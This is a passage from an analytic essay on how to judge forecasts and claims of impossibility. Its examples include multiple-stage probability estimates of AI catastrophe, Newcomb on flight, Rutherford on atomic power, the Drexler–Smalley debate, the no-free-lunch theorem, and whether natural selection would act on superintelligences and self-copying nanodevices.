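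A question that lists five routes to a catastrophe and describes everything else as "things turn out fine" will tend to get a higher estimate of the catastrophe's probability than one that lists five ways of averting it, even if both lists are accurate. A fairer question would describe both outcomes in about the same detail, although nobody can say exactly what counts as the same detail for events that have never happened.

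### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive:

1. the early free-for-all;
2. heightened scrutiny;
3. the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire;
4. the winnowing of the field;
5. the accumulation of delegates;
6. the endgame.

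Silver gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each stage, and six halves multiplied together make 1.6 per cent.

Trump won the nomination. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported. But the result alone doesn't show that 2 per cent was a bad estimate, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen.

Yudkowsky made a better objection in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He thought Silver's method was at fault, and he had already been warning people against it under the name "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, another version of the argument, gives the evidence. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 per cent. Silver's figures implied 25 per cent, because two stages remained at 50 per cent each. According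 to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver may have been right to start with a low number, and his more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have no more than an even chance at each of the last two.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the stages are independent. If they are, and each of the six has a 50 per cent chance, the overall probability is 1.6 per cent. If passing the first stage shows that Trump is stronger than he looked, and this raises his chance at each later stage to 80 per cent, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 16 per cent, about ten times as high.

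Yudkowsky also complained that people dislike giving probabilities close to 100 per cent, so a forecaster who splits a nearly certain event into many stages makes it look doubtful. If ten stages each have a true chance of 99 per cent, the overall chance is about 90 per cent, but someone who cautiously puts each stage at 90 per cent will get about 35 per cent. A sceptic who wants a low number can always add more stages. The listed stages may not all be necessary either, because there may be other ways to reach the same outcome.

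Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's stage-by-stage estimate for cryonics (preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them), and Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He said he had wanted cryonics to work and, before building his model, had chosen the probability at which he would sign up. He also argued that going through the stages makes people consider each step and helps them avoid the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a project will take or how much can go wrong). Multiplying the stages' probabilities can't be a fallacy in itself, because the chain rule is a theorem of probability and gives the right answer whenever its inputs are right.

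Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky founded, used the objection against Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of about 5 per cent for an AI catastrophe. Soares thought the risk was far higher, and that splitting it into stages had helped make the estimate small. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further and claims that the approach gives systematically low answers, using AI takeover as its example, although its author is only 75 per cent confident that the essay's claims are largely correct.

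Carlsmith can reply that his probabilities were already conditional, as the chain rule requires. It is harder to establish whether he fully imagined the earlier premises coming true. His fifth premise applies only if companies have deployed dangerous systems and the damage has passed $1 trillion. Someone living in that world might well put the chance of losing control at more than 40 per cent. Raising his two 40 per cent figures to 60 and the fourth premise from 65 to 80 gives about 14 per cent, nearly three times his answer. Soares's objection doesn't show that these higher figures are right, but it is a reason to recheck the original three.

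Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe. This is his version of the "all other problems" category, which people in the fault-tree experiments greatly underestimated. The experiments don't show how much a philosopher would underestimate it, but it is probably the number in his calculation that most needs a second opinion.

Listing more routes to an outcome can cause the opposite error. Soares has argued that an AI catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning it can happen in many separate ways, while a good outcome needs many things to go right. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that such arguments can inflate a probability just as a long list of stages can shrink it. If a catastrophe has ten independent routes, each with a true chance of 1 per cent, the total is about 10 per cent. Someone who has trouble telling 1 per cent from 5 per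 cent, and writes down 5 for each route, will get about 40 per cent. Counting stages or routes therefore can't settle whether Carlsmith or Soares is closer to the truth.

### When an "if" becomes a "then"

A conditional sentence makes no claim about whether its first half is true. In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann accused writers on the ethics of nanotechnology of forgetting this. A typical argument of this kind would start from the claim that if brain implants ever let people read one another's minds, privacy would disappear, and conclude that society must decide now who may own the implants. The technology is merely possible at the start of the argument, but by the end it seems to be on its way. Nordmann thought this was harmful because ethical concern is scarce, and philosophers who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies that laboratories are developing.

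In a 2008 reply, Rebecca Roache accepted that people can waste ethical concern but doubted that avoiding speculation would prevent it, since questions about existing technologies can also be trivial. Some questions about unlikely technologies are important. She also argued that we need to work out what we value most, and that thinking through unlikely scenarios can help. For example, a thought experiment about a mind-reading implant may show what people value about privacy, even if nobody ever builds one.

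I think Roache is right that low probability alone isn't a good reason to stop thinking about a possible future. How much attention it deserves depends on its probability, what is at stake, and whether thinking about it early makes any difference. Nordmann's complaint is strongest against writers who start with a small probability and then omit it from their conclusion. Carlsmith's list makes this mistake hard to make because its first entry is the chance that the technology arrives at all.

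Grba (2025) makes a related complaint in *Insidious Imaginaries*, arguing that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* treats the possibility of superintelligence as obviously plausible and never explains how it would come about. That would leave the whole book resting on an unexamined assumption, but Bostrom devotes a chapter to possible paths, including machine intelligence and brain emulation. A critic who finds those paths unconvincing would have to say which step fails.

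### Forecasts and wishes in "AI 2040"

The AI Futures Project released the scenario "AI 2040" in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development under a treaty that each can verify, and humanity hands control of the world to AI systems in 2040. The group had hired a part-time consultant to criticise drafts, and asked for the remaining criticisms to appear at the launch. The consultant disclosed the payment and said the group hadn't reviewed the published critique.

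The critic's main complaint was that the scenario is an optimistic forecast, rather than a plain forecast or a set of recommendations. It leaves out both what its authors think implausible and what they think undesirable, so when an event does appear, readers can't tell whether the authors want it, don't mind it, or dislike it but consider it realistic. The handover in 2040 could be the best future they can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one people could most easily be persuaded to aim for. In the story, alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) becomes a science in 2038, and people begin to trust the systems in 2039. The critic wanted a far slower handover, because most people could not understand and consent to such a change in two years.

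The critic similarly doubted that anyone, including people who favour faster AI development, wants the scenario's pace of progress after the treaty, "five centuries in five years". If that pace was chosen because nothing slower seemed politically possible, readers should be able to dispute that political claim. The critic also worried about the assumption that the two countries would race without the treaty, since a widely read story that treats a race as the default may encourage one.

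A reader replied that the scenario's appendices discuss how plausible and desirable its policies are, and that a separate section covers the handover. That answers part of the complaint, but doesn't help people who read only the story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said he had some sympathy with the criticisms, but spent most of his reply rejecting a different one, that the group had uncritically accepted a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Another reader asked for a probability for the whole scenario, and expected the number to be too low to be worth thinking about.

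A probability for the whole scenario would be useful, but it wouldn't separate the wishes from the forecasts. To do that, the authors would have to mark each major event with how likely they think it is, given the story so far, and whether they want it to happen. The critic had suggested a smaller change, removing every date after the treaty, but the authors kept them. The critic's reason was that the pace from then on would depend on things nobody can predict, such as alignment research and how people vote.

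## When can a general principle rule a scenario out?

If a general principle rules a scenario out, nobody has to list the scenario's premises or weigh them. Conservation of energy does this for perpetual motion machines. Suppose an inventor offers an engine that drives a pump for ever without fuel. A critic doesn't need to study the wheels and magnets. After one full cycle the engine is back in the state it started from, so the energy stored inside it hasn't changed, and

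work out = energy in − change in stored energy = energy in − 0.

If nothing goes in, no work comes out.

This argument applies only if the engine receives nothing from outside and returns to its starting state. Anyone can check both conditions by measuring what crosses the casing and inspecting the engine after a long run. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, describe an apparent exception. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium kept itself slightly warmer than its surroundings without any outside supply of energy. This didn't violate conservation of energy, because radium doesn't return to its starting state. It slowly turns into other elements, releasing energy stored in its atoms.

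The same reasoning gives a test for any principle. Write the principle as "whenever conditions C hold, outcome E follows". It rules out a scenario only if C holds in the scenario and the scenario contradicts E. A scenario S that contradicts E can therefore happen only if C fails or the principle is false, so

P(S) ≤ P(C fails) + P(the principle is false).

Someone might be 99.99 per cent sure of a law of physics but only 60 per cent sure that its conditions will hold in 2100. Even if the law rules the scenario out under those conditions, that person could still give the scenario a probability of up to about 40 per cent.

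Physical laws rule out an outcome no matter how clever the designer is, but they usually rule out only extreme claims. Conservation of energy, for example, doesn't rule out any engine that burns fuel. Mathematical theorems are certain given their assumptions, but those assumptions may not fit the case. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that some angles can't be trisected with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but as Archimedes knew, any angle can be trisected if the ruler has two marks on it. Some mathematical results, such as the Price equation in biology, are identities that rule out nothing without facts about the case. Empirical regularities, which are patterns in past cases, can make a scenario less likely but can't rule it out, because whatever produced the pattern may stop.

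### Newcomb's flying machine

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, argued in McClure's Magazine in September 1901 that a practical flying machine was nearly impossible. He repeated the argument in The Independent. Todayinsci, a site that collects scientific quotations, dates the second article to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

Newcomb's main principle came from geometry. If a designer doubles every length in a machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing must support twice as much weight. A tiny machine might carry a button around a room, but after enough doublings it couldn't lift itself. Newcomb (1906), in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, which reprints the later article, cited flying animals as evidence. Most are small insects, and the largest is the condor,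 which reportedly struggles to fly after a large meal.

The geometry is correct, but it compares machines of the same design flying at the same speed. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer can change the design as the machine grows. Newcomb agreed and limited his law to machines "on the same model throughout". Lift also rises with the square of speed, so a machine twice as long only has to fly about 1.41 times as fast to stay up. Newcomb knew that speed could solve the problem of lift. In the same essay, he estimated that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet a second. He worried instead about the weight of the engine and how the pilot would stop.

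The Wrights' machine had about 510 square feet of wing, five times the area of Newcomb's flat surface, and could fly far more slowly. Orville Wright's telegram to his father, which *The Achievement of Flight* reproduces, gives an average speed through the air of 31 miles an hour, or about 45 feet a second.

Newcomb's law also doesn't determine the size at which flight becomes impossible. A model that can lift ten times its own weight can be enlarged to ten times its length before it can only just lift itself, so the limit depends on how much the original model can lift relative to its weight. Newcomb asked how many times a machine could be enlarged and still fly, but never worked it out. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he predicted that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Samuel Langley had already flown unmanned steam-powered models weighing about 25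 pounds in 1896.

Newcomb's geometric argument could rule out flight only with the added premise that no known materials and engine were strong and light enough. He wrote in 1901 that a machine to carry even one man would take "some new metal or some new force". By 1903 he thought it as well demonstrated as any physical fact that long flights were impossible with known materials and forces. But this was a guess about engineering that the geometry did not support. The Wrights flew with materials and an engine type that were already known: spruce, cotton cloth, steel wire and a petrol engine.

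### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association that hopes of atomic power were "moonshine". How much he meant to exclude depends on which report is accurate. Badash and colleagues quote a version in which he said that nobody could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Neither the Times report, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), nor Nature's paraphrase, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes that limit. According to A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, he added that commercial control of atomic energy was unlikely ever to come.

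Rutherford compared the energy released with the energy put in. In his laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts. The protons in their newer apparatus carried up to 0.7 million electronvolts each. Roughly one proton in 25 would have had to split a nucleus to recover the energy put into the beam, but only a tiny fraction did.

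This budget assumes that the experimenters must pay for every reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who read about the speech in a London newspaper, realised that autumn that the assumption could fail. If a nucleus absorbs one neutron and gives off two, each reaction can start others at no further cost. When each reaction causes k more on average, and k is below 1, a single starting reaction leads to

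1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

reactions in total. That is 100 reactions if k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, although in practice the fuel runs out.

Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this. He first suspected beryllium because of an error in the published mass of helium. Chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split, and the first reactor ran in December 1942.

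The limited version of Rutherford's statement was therefore true in 1933 but didn't rule out what happened in 1942. The version in Eve's biography was a forecast, which an energy budget for one method couldn't support. Rutherford may not have believed the forecast himself. The historian John Jenkin, whose paper Backreaction summarises, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. Badash and colleagues suggest, more simply, that wild speculation irritated him.

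### Smalley, Drexler and the missing fingers

In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right position. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, thought they were physically impossible. The subtitle of his September 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, says such robots will "never" arrive. He argued that a reaction involves many atoms at once, so the machine would need many tiny fingers to control them, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

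*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters between the two men. Drexler replied that Smalley had attacked a machine nobody had proposed, one that uses fingers to handle individual atoms. He argued that an assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours without fingers to hold them, and that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules in living cells without fingers.

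Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry and based a new argument on their limits. Enzymes work in water, and living things can't make steel or a crystal of silicon, so an assembler would either be limited to the sort of thing biology makes or need a chemistry nobody knew. Drexler answered that his machines would use conveyors and positioning devices instead of water and enzymes, and would keep molecules away from anything they shouldn't react with. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

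The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presented Smalley's remarks about enzymes as a concession, although in his last letter Smalley still insisted that the assembler can't work. But how many reactions are possible is a question for experiment, and experimenters have begun to answer it. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms on a silicon surface at 4 kelvin, far too cold for liquid water. The tool is a single molecule with three legs and a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. The experimenters remove the cap and take a hydrogen atom off the target, which leaves an open bond. They then repeatedly bring the tool and the surface together and pull them apart until the carbon stays on the silicon.

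Smalley wrote that any such system would need a liquid, but these reactions don't need one. His worry about unwanted reactions is still reasonable, because *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports that the same approach and retreat can instead pull a silicon atom off the surface. Transferring two carbon atoms at a time is also very far from the factory Drexler envisaged, which could build another factory.

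### No free lunch

In November 2017 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published an essay called "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", in which he disputed the loop of self-improving machines that Good and Chalmers described. Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, because according to the "no free lunch" theorem no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. On this view, a machine can only be good at particular kinds of problem.

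David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem for search problems in 1997. It applies to a finite set of options, each with a score that a searcher learns only by trying it. Any two search methods that never repeat an option do equally well on average after the same number of tries, provided the average gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores.

An example with three boxes shows why the averaging matters. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens the first box and finds a coin. Four arrangements remain. The second box holds a coin in two of them, and the third box also holds a coin in two, so the first coin gives no clue about where to look next.

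Now suppose the world is slightly orderly, in that the middle box never differs from both its neighbours. This rules out two arrangements. If a searcher finds a coin in the first box, three arrangements remain. The second box holds a coin in two of them and the third box in only one, so the searcher is twice as likely to find a coin in the second box as in the third.

The theorem applies only when all possible problems are weighted equally, and that condition fails in a world that has patterns to learn. Yudkowsky made this objection in a reply to Chollet in December 2017. Real problems come from a universe with fairly simple laws, and a mind that learns those laws can do better on a huge range of problems at once. If the theorem applied to the problems people face, it would also imply that people solve them no better than chimpanzees do.

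Chollet also made arguments that don't need the theorem. One was that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace because each new result takes more effort. This empirical regularity is some evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it comes entirely from research by humans.

Chollet himself noted in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, and that the tasks that matter in our universe aren't distributed that way. He still treats intelligence as relative to a range of tasks, and defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build AGI, and said his estimate of the time until AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five. He can still consistently reject an intelligence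 explosion, because machines could match people and then keep improving at a steady pace.

### The failures people remember

Drexler's open letter quotes Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong. Newcomb's doubts about aeroplanes and Rutherford's about nuclear power are weak evidence for this, since they are famous only because they turned out to be wrong. If scientists had made 1,000 claims of impossibility and 20 were wrong, a book of famous blunders would include some of those 20 and none of the other 980.

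Newcomb got other cases right. In his essay on flying machines, he also dismissed a balloon that would float because its thin shell contained a vacuum. He argued that no known substance would withstand the pressure of the air outside, and nobody has flown one since. Both arguments appeal to the limits of known materials. But an engineer can calculate what the balloon's shell must withstand because the air pressure is known, whereas Newcomb never calculated how strong or light a flying machine's parts had to be.

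In his 1901 article, Newcomb describes a Congress-funded expedition to Texas that tried to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who correctly called the idea absurd. Newcomb compared it to blowing up the water in New York Harbor to make a high tide.

To build a fair reference class for claims of impossibility, someone would have to collect them, including forgotten ones like these, without regard to how they turned out. Newcomb also warned against the opposite mistake of arguing, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible".

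### Why didn't evolution do it already?

Newcomb's point about the condor was partly an argument from evolution, suggesting that if much heavier animals could fly, some would. Much heavier animals did once fly. The largest pterosaurs, flying reptiles that died out with the dinosaurs, may have weighed more than 200 kilograms.

Rutherford made a similar argument about atoms. He told his friend Arthur Smithells not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible, it would have happened long ago on such an old planet. In a sense it had, because French scientists discovered in 1972 that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had worked as natural reactors about two billion years ago.

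Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg made this style of argument testable in "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009), a paper about enhancing human beings with drugs, genetic changes or other means. Evolution has had a very long time to adjust the human body, so a proposed improvement may well have a hidden drawback. They therefore ask anyone who proposes one why, if it is such a good idea, people haven't already evolved that way. They call this the "evolutionary optimality challenge" and describe three kinds of good answer.

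One kind of answer is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy might have been a net disadvantage, but most people in rich countries now have food to spare.

People also want something different from what evolution favours. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, so it is unlikely to have given people an easy way to switch off their fertility, but many people find that contraception makes their lives better.

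Finally, the improvement may be out of evolution's reach. The appendix can become dangerously inflamed, and people live well without one. But a slightly smaller appendix may be more likely to become inflamed, in which case selection can't gradually eliminate it, though a surgeon can remove it in one operation. The same answer applies to Newcomb's condor, because evolution could not produce a petrol engine.

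The principle that evolution has already found the best design applies only if the environment hasn't changed, our goal matches what evolution selected for, and evolution could have reached the alternative. Anyone proposing an improvement therefore needs to explain which condition fails, and researchers can check that explanation. If the supporter of a memory drug argues that our ancestors couldn't get enough food to fuel a better memory, we would expect the drug to make the body use more energy. If it doesn't, the supporter needs another explanation. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the drug is harmful, but it is a good reason to look for side effects before selling it.

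### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Karl Popper thought that discoveries like Szilard's make it impossible to predict the course of history. His argument, from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), has two main premises:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.

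It follows that nobody can predict the future course of history. Popper supported the second premise by arguing that no scientific predictor can work out its own future results in advance. Someone who could deduce today exactly what physicists will discover in 2040 would already have discovered it.

The argument is much stronger against predicting the content of a discovery than against predicting its timing. A drug company can predict that by June it will know whether a treatment works, even though it can't yet know the answer. The argument also doesn't rule out giving a probability that some discovery will come within 20 years.

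Popper's distinction between trends and laws does count against treating progress itself as a law. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this idea to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration". He applied the law to thought as well, and predicted that technological progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil's later version allows each technology to level off, but assumes that a new one always takes over, so overall progress keeps growing exponentially. The next technology usually depends on something that nobody has discovered yet. Kurzweil can reply that he predicts only that there will be one, and the past record gives him some support, but Popper insisted that a trend can end when the conditions behind it change.

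Popper wrote that his argument did not rule out conditional forecasts, such as those economists make when they test a theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Nordhaus's model is a conditional forecast of what happens to growth if firms can readily replace labour with computers. Most of Carlsmith's premises are also conditional. Fisher and Severini describe Bostrom as claiming that a "posthuman" future will come if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Bostrom thinks both conditions probably hold but that neither is guaranteed.

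Popper's argument still bears on whether the conditions will be met. It is a reason for Carlsmith to be less sure of his 65 per cent estimate that the technology will arrive by 2070, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Szilard could work out what would follow from the missing discovery without knowing when it would come. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent describing the laws of a nuclear chain reaction, more than four years before anyone knew that uranium could sustain one.

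## Does natural selection operate wherever there is competition?

Hanson relied on natural selection to predict how superintelligences would behave, and many later arguments about the distant future do the same. How widely the principle applies depends on what conditions selection requires. Perry Metzger and Yudkowsky argued about this in January 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and other radical technologies. Metzger wrote that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation", because selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their traits. Yudkowsky replied with six further conditions, and Metzger answered each of them on 4 January in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*.

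| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's answer |
|---|---|
| Frequent death frees up resources | Many single-celled species have no fixed lifespan and still evolve. Death will stay common anyway, especially when less prepared entities meet better prepared ones |
| Several types with heritable traits compete | Any change at all creates different types |
| The traits vary substantially | A little variation is enough at the start, and more will arise. Even different experiences could give some entities an advantage |
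| Reproduction varies substantially | Slight advantages grow large over time, like compound interest |
| Heritable traits correlate with reproduction | This is crucial for DNA, but probably matters less if entities design their descendants |
| All this continues for many generations | Breeders have changed animals astoundingly in about six to twelve generations |

Metzger's answer about death confuses dying with ageing. Bacteria may hardly age, but they starve, and viruses and predators kill them in vast numbers. Yudkowsky's condition is also too strong, because a population with room to grow can change without any deaths. In Godfrey-Smith's example, the population changes because one type of organism divides faster than the other. Deaths become necessary once resources run out and a newcomer can only take a place that another organism has left.

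On how many generations selection needs, Metzger cited Russian experiments in domesticating wild animals, presumably Dmitry Belyaev's work with foxes. Belyaev's team bred only the tamest foxes, about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were in the tamest class. Selection can therefore work within a few generations, but only if some members of the population reproduce far more than others.

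Yudkowsky also argued that selection uses up variation, since the winning type replaces the rest. Metzger answered that he could see billions of species. But mutation keeps supplying living things with new variants, which machines that copy themselves exactly might lack.

Metzger's largest concession was about the correlation between traits and reproduction. If entities design their descendants, a trait can spread because the designers want it, whether or not ancestors with that trait left more descendants. He still expected competition to limit what the designers could do, and pointed out that companies, societies and investment strategies evolve without genes. But neither he nor Yudkowsky said how large the effect of selection would be.

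### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates selection from every other cause of change. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from definitions alone. The equation describes how a population changes between two times, with its earlier members sorted into types numbered i = 1, 2, 3, ….

- **qᵢ** is the share of the earlier population that belongs to type i.
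- **zᵢ** is type i's value for some trait, such as height or speed.
- **wᵢ** is type i's fitness, the number of descendants per member.
- **w̄** and **z̄** are the averages of w and z across the earlier population.
- **q′ᵢ** is the share of the later population that descends from type i, so q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄.
- **z′ᵢ** is the average trait value among those descendants.
- **Δ** means a change, so Δzᵢ = z′ᵢ − zᵢ.

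The change in the population's average trait is

Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ,

where Σ means "add up over all types". Adding and subtracting Σ q′ᵢzᵢ gives

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢΔzᵢ.

Now replace q′ᵢ with qᵢwᵢ/w̄. The left-hand sum becomes (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄)/w̄. The part in brackets is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which statisticians call a covariance. The other sum becomes the average of wΔz, divided by w̄. Multiplying everything by w̄ gives the usual form,

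w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz),

where E means the average over the earlier population.

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants, and zero when the trait makes no difference to how many descendants they leave. E(wΔz) is the transmission term. It measures how descendants differ from their ancestors, giving more weight to ancestors with more descendants.

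Suppose half of a population of self-copying machines have speed 1 and leave one descendant each, while the other half have speed 3 and leave two each. Average fitness is 1.5 and average speed is 2. The covariance between fitness and speed is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, so selection alone raises average speed by 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If every descendant is also 0.5 slower than its ancestor, average speed instead falls by 0.17, even though the fast machines leave twice as many descendants.

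The Price equation is an identity, so it holds whatever happens. If lightning strikes or a new food source appears, the effect goes into the transmission term. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield have called the equation a tautology that achieves nothing. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank thinks he was the first to call it a mathematical tautology, but he meant that it rewrites a quantity in another form, which can reveal relations that were hard to see before. In *Price's equation made clear* (2020), Andy Gardner similarly values it mainly as a general theory of selection, and less as a way to predict evolutionary change.

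The Price equation can't settle the argument between Metzger and Yudkowsky, because it is an identity and holds whatever happens. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between any two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, but the Price equation doesn't give the size of either of its terms. Someone has to measure or assume them, and both can change by the next generation. Metzger's comparison with gravitation therefore goes far beyond what the mathematics supports. Yudkowsky's conditions describe what makes the selection term large and keeps it large.

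### A one-point advantage

Metzger was right that small advantages compound. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population carries a trait and that the carriers grow by 2 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 1 per cent. Each year the ratio of carriers to others rises by a factor of 1.02/1.01. It has to go from 1:99 to 1:1 before carriers make up half the population, which takes

ln 99 / ln(1.02/1.01) ≈ 466 years.

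To put this into the Price equation, let z be 1 for a carrier and 0 for anyone else. The average z̄ is then q, the share of the population that carries the trait, and the covariance is q(1 − q) × 0.01. In the first year the covariance is 0.000099, so the carriers' share rises by about 0.01 percentage points. It rises about 25 times as fast when carriers reach half the population.

By then the whole population is about 200 times its original size. If there isn't room for that, some members must die for others to take their place, as Yudkowsky said.

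If 1 per cent of carriers lose the trait each year and then grow at the ordinary rate, the transmission term is −0.01 × 1.02 × 0.01, or −0.000102, which slightly more than cancels the 0.000099 from selection. Over 466 years, the carriers' share of the population falls from 1 per cent to about 0.87 per cent. The table shows where their share settles at different rates of loss.

| Carriers that lose the trait each year | Carriers' share in the long run |
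|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 49% |
| 1% | 0% |

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, treats this kind of balance as common, because selection often pushes a trait one way while changes during transmission push it back. Hanson's argument about discount rates faces the same problem. If patient agents grow slightly faster than impatient ones, patience takes over a star system only if they also pass it on faithfully. In this example, patience would not take over if one patient agent in a hundred defected each year.

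### Companies and nanodevices

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in November 2007. His essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* opens with Metzger's remark about gravitation and asks how much selection pressure there would be. He lists seven properties that together produce a lot of it:

1. The entities replicate.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. Their reproduction varies substantially.
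4. The characteristics and reproduction stay correlated.
5. Descendants inherit the characteristics very accurately over many generations.
6. New members often make up a significant part of the breeding population.
7. All of this remains true through many iterations.

The conclusion had changed too. In 2004 the conditions were supposed to produce a "noticeable amount of selection pressure", but in 2007 Yudkowsky wanted enough pressure to build complex adaptations, such as an eye. That takes much more selection, so he could set much stricter conditions.

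He thought companies fail to meet the conditions for natural selection mainly because they don't pass on their traits reliably. They compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, who can't be copied into the new company. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can't accumulate for more than about four generations. By contrast, DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. At that accuracy, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage can take 768 generations to spread and still be there for another gene to build on.

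Bankruptcy removes badly run companies, so the survivors are better than average. Yudkowsky compared this to the night sky, where stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible. Long-lived stars don't pass on their longevity, so we don't expect later stars to develop parts that make them burn longer. He also compared how much information bankruptcy and human design supply. A test that half of all companies fail supplies one bit, and one that seven in eight fail supplies three, so a business practice that takes hundreds of bits to specify must come mostly from the people who designed it.

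Natural selection might fail to operate on self-copying nanodevices for the opposite reason: they could copy themselves too accurately. The Foresight Institute had suggested encrypting a device's instructions so that a single wrong bit would scramble all of them. A damaged copy would then almost never work, leaving hardly any variation for selection to act on. Errors outside the instructions could still spread. For example, a robot arm that misses a carbon atom might build another arm with the same fault. But Yudkowsky imagined that such a fault would shorten the copying time only from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The fault would correlate perfectly with faster copying, but the covariance would be tiny because copying times would hardly differ.

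With that advantage, the faulty devices would need roughly 660 million doublings to go from 1 per cent of the population to half. But a population that started with one device and doubled every 1,000 seconds would use up the atoms in the visible universe after about 266 doublings, or three days. After that, selection could continue only if old devices broke down or were destroyed, and devices built of diamond might last a very long time.

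One commenter thought the essay's standard was too strict. Suppose someone builds nanodevices with a circuit that stops them copying after a while, and one copy lacks it. Its descendants would multiply exponentially. This could be catastrophic, even though it takes only one step of selection and no new complex structure. Similarly, the commenter argued, a type of space coloniser in Hanson's scenario that was very rare at the start could dominate the frontier without becoming any more complex.

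This objection limits what the essay proves. Hanson needs selection only to make an existing preference for expansion more common, which requires some variation, fairly faithful copying and room to grow. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger against someone who expects unplanned evolution to produce new abilities in machines.

Other readers doubted that designers would accept the safeguards' drawbacks. One argued that encryption would be a competitive handicap, because a device would constantly have to decrypt its own instructions and couldn't adapt to a changing environment. In a later discussion, *intelligence or evolution*, a participant suggested that a superintelligence would lose very little if it could prevent every future copying error by giving up 0.001 per cent of its resources for a different safeguard, extra storage. That figure is only an illustration, but error-correcting codes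 do quickly become more reliable as they add redundant data. However, they preserve whatever variation exists at the start, so they don't stop selection among machines that different people designed with different goals.

### When someone designs the descendants

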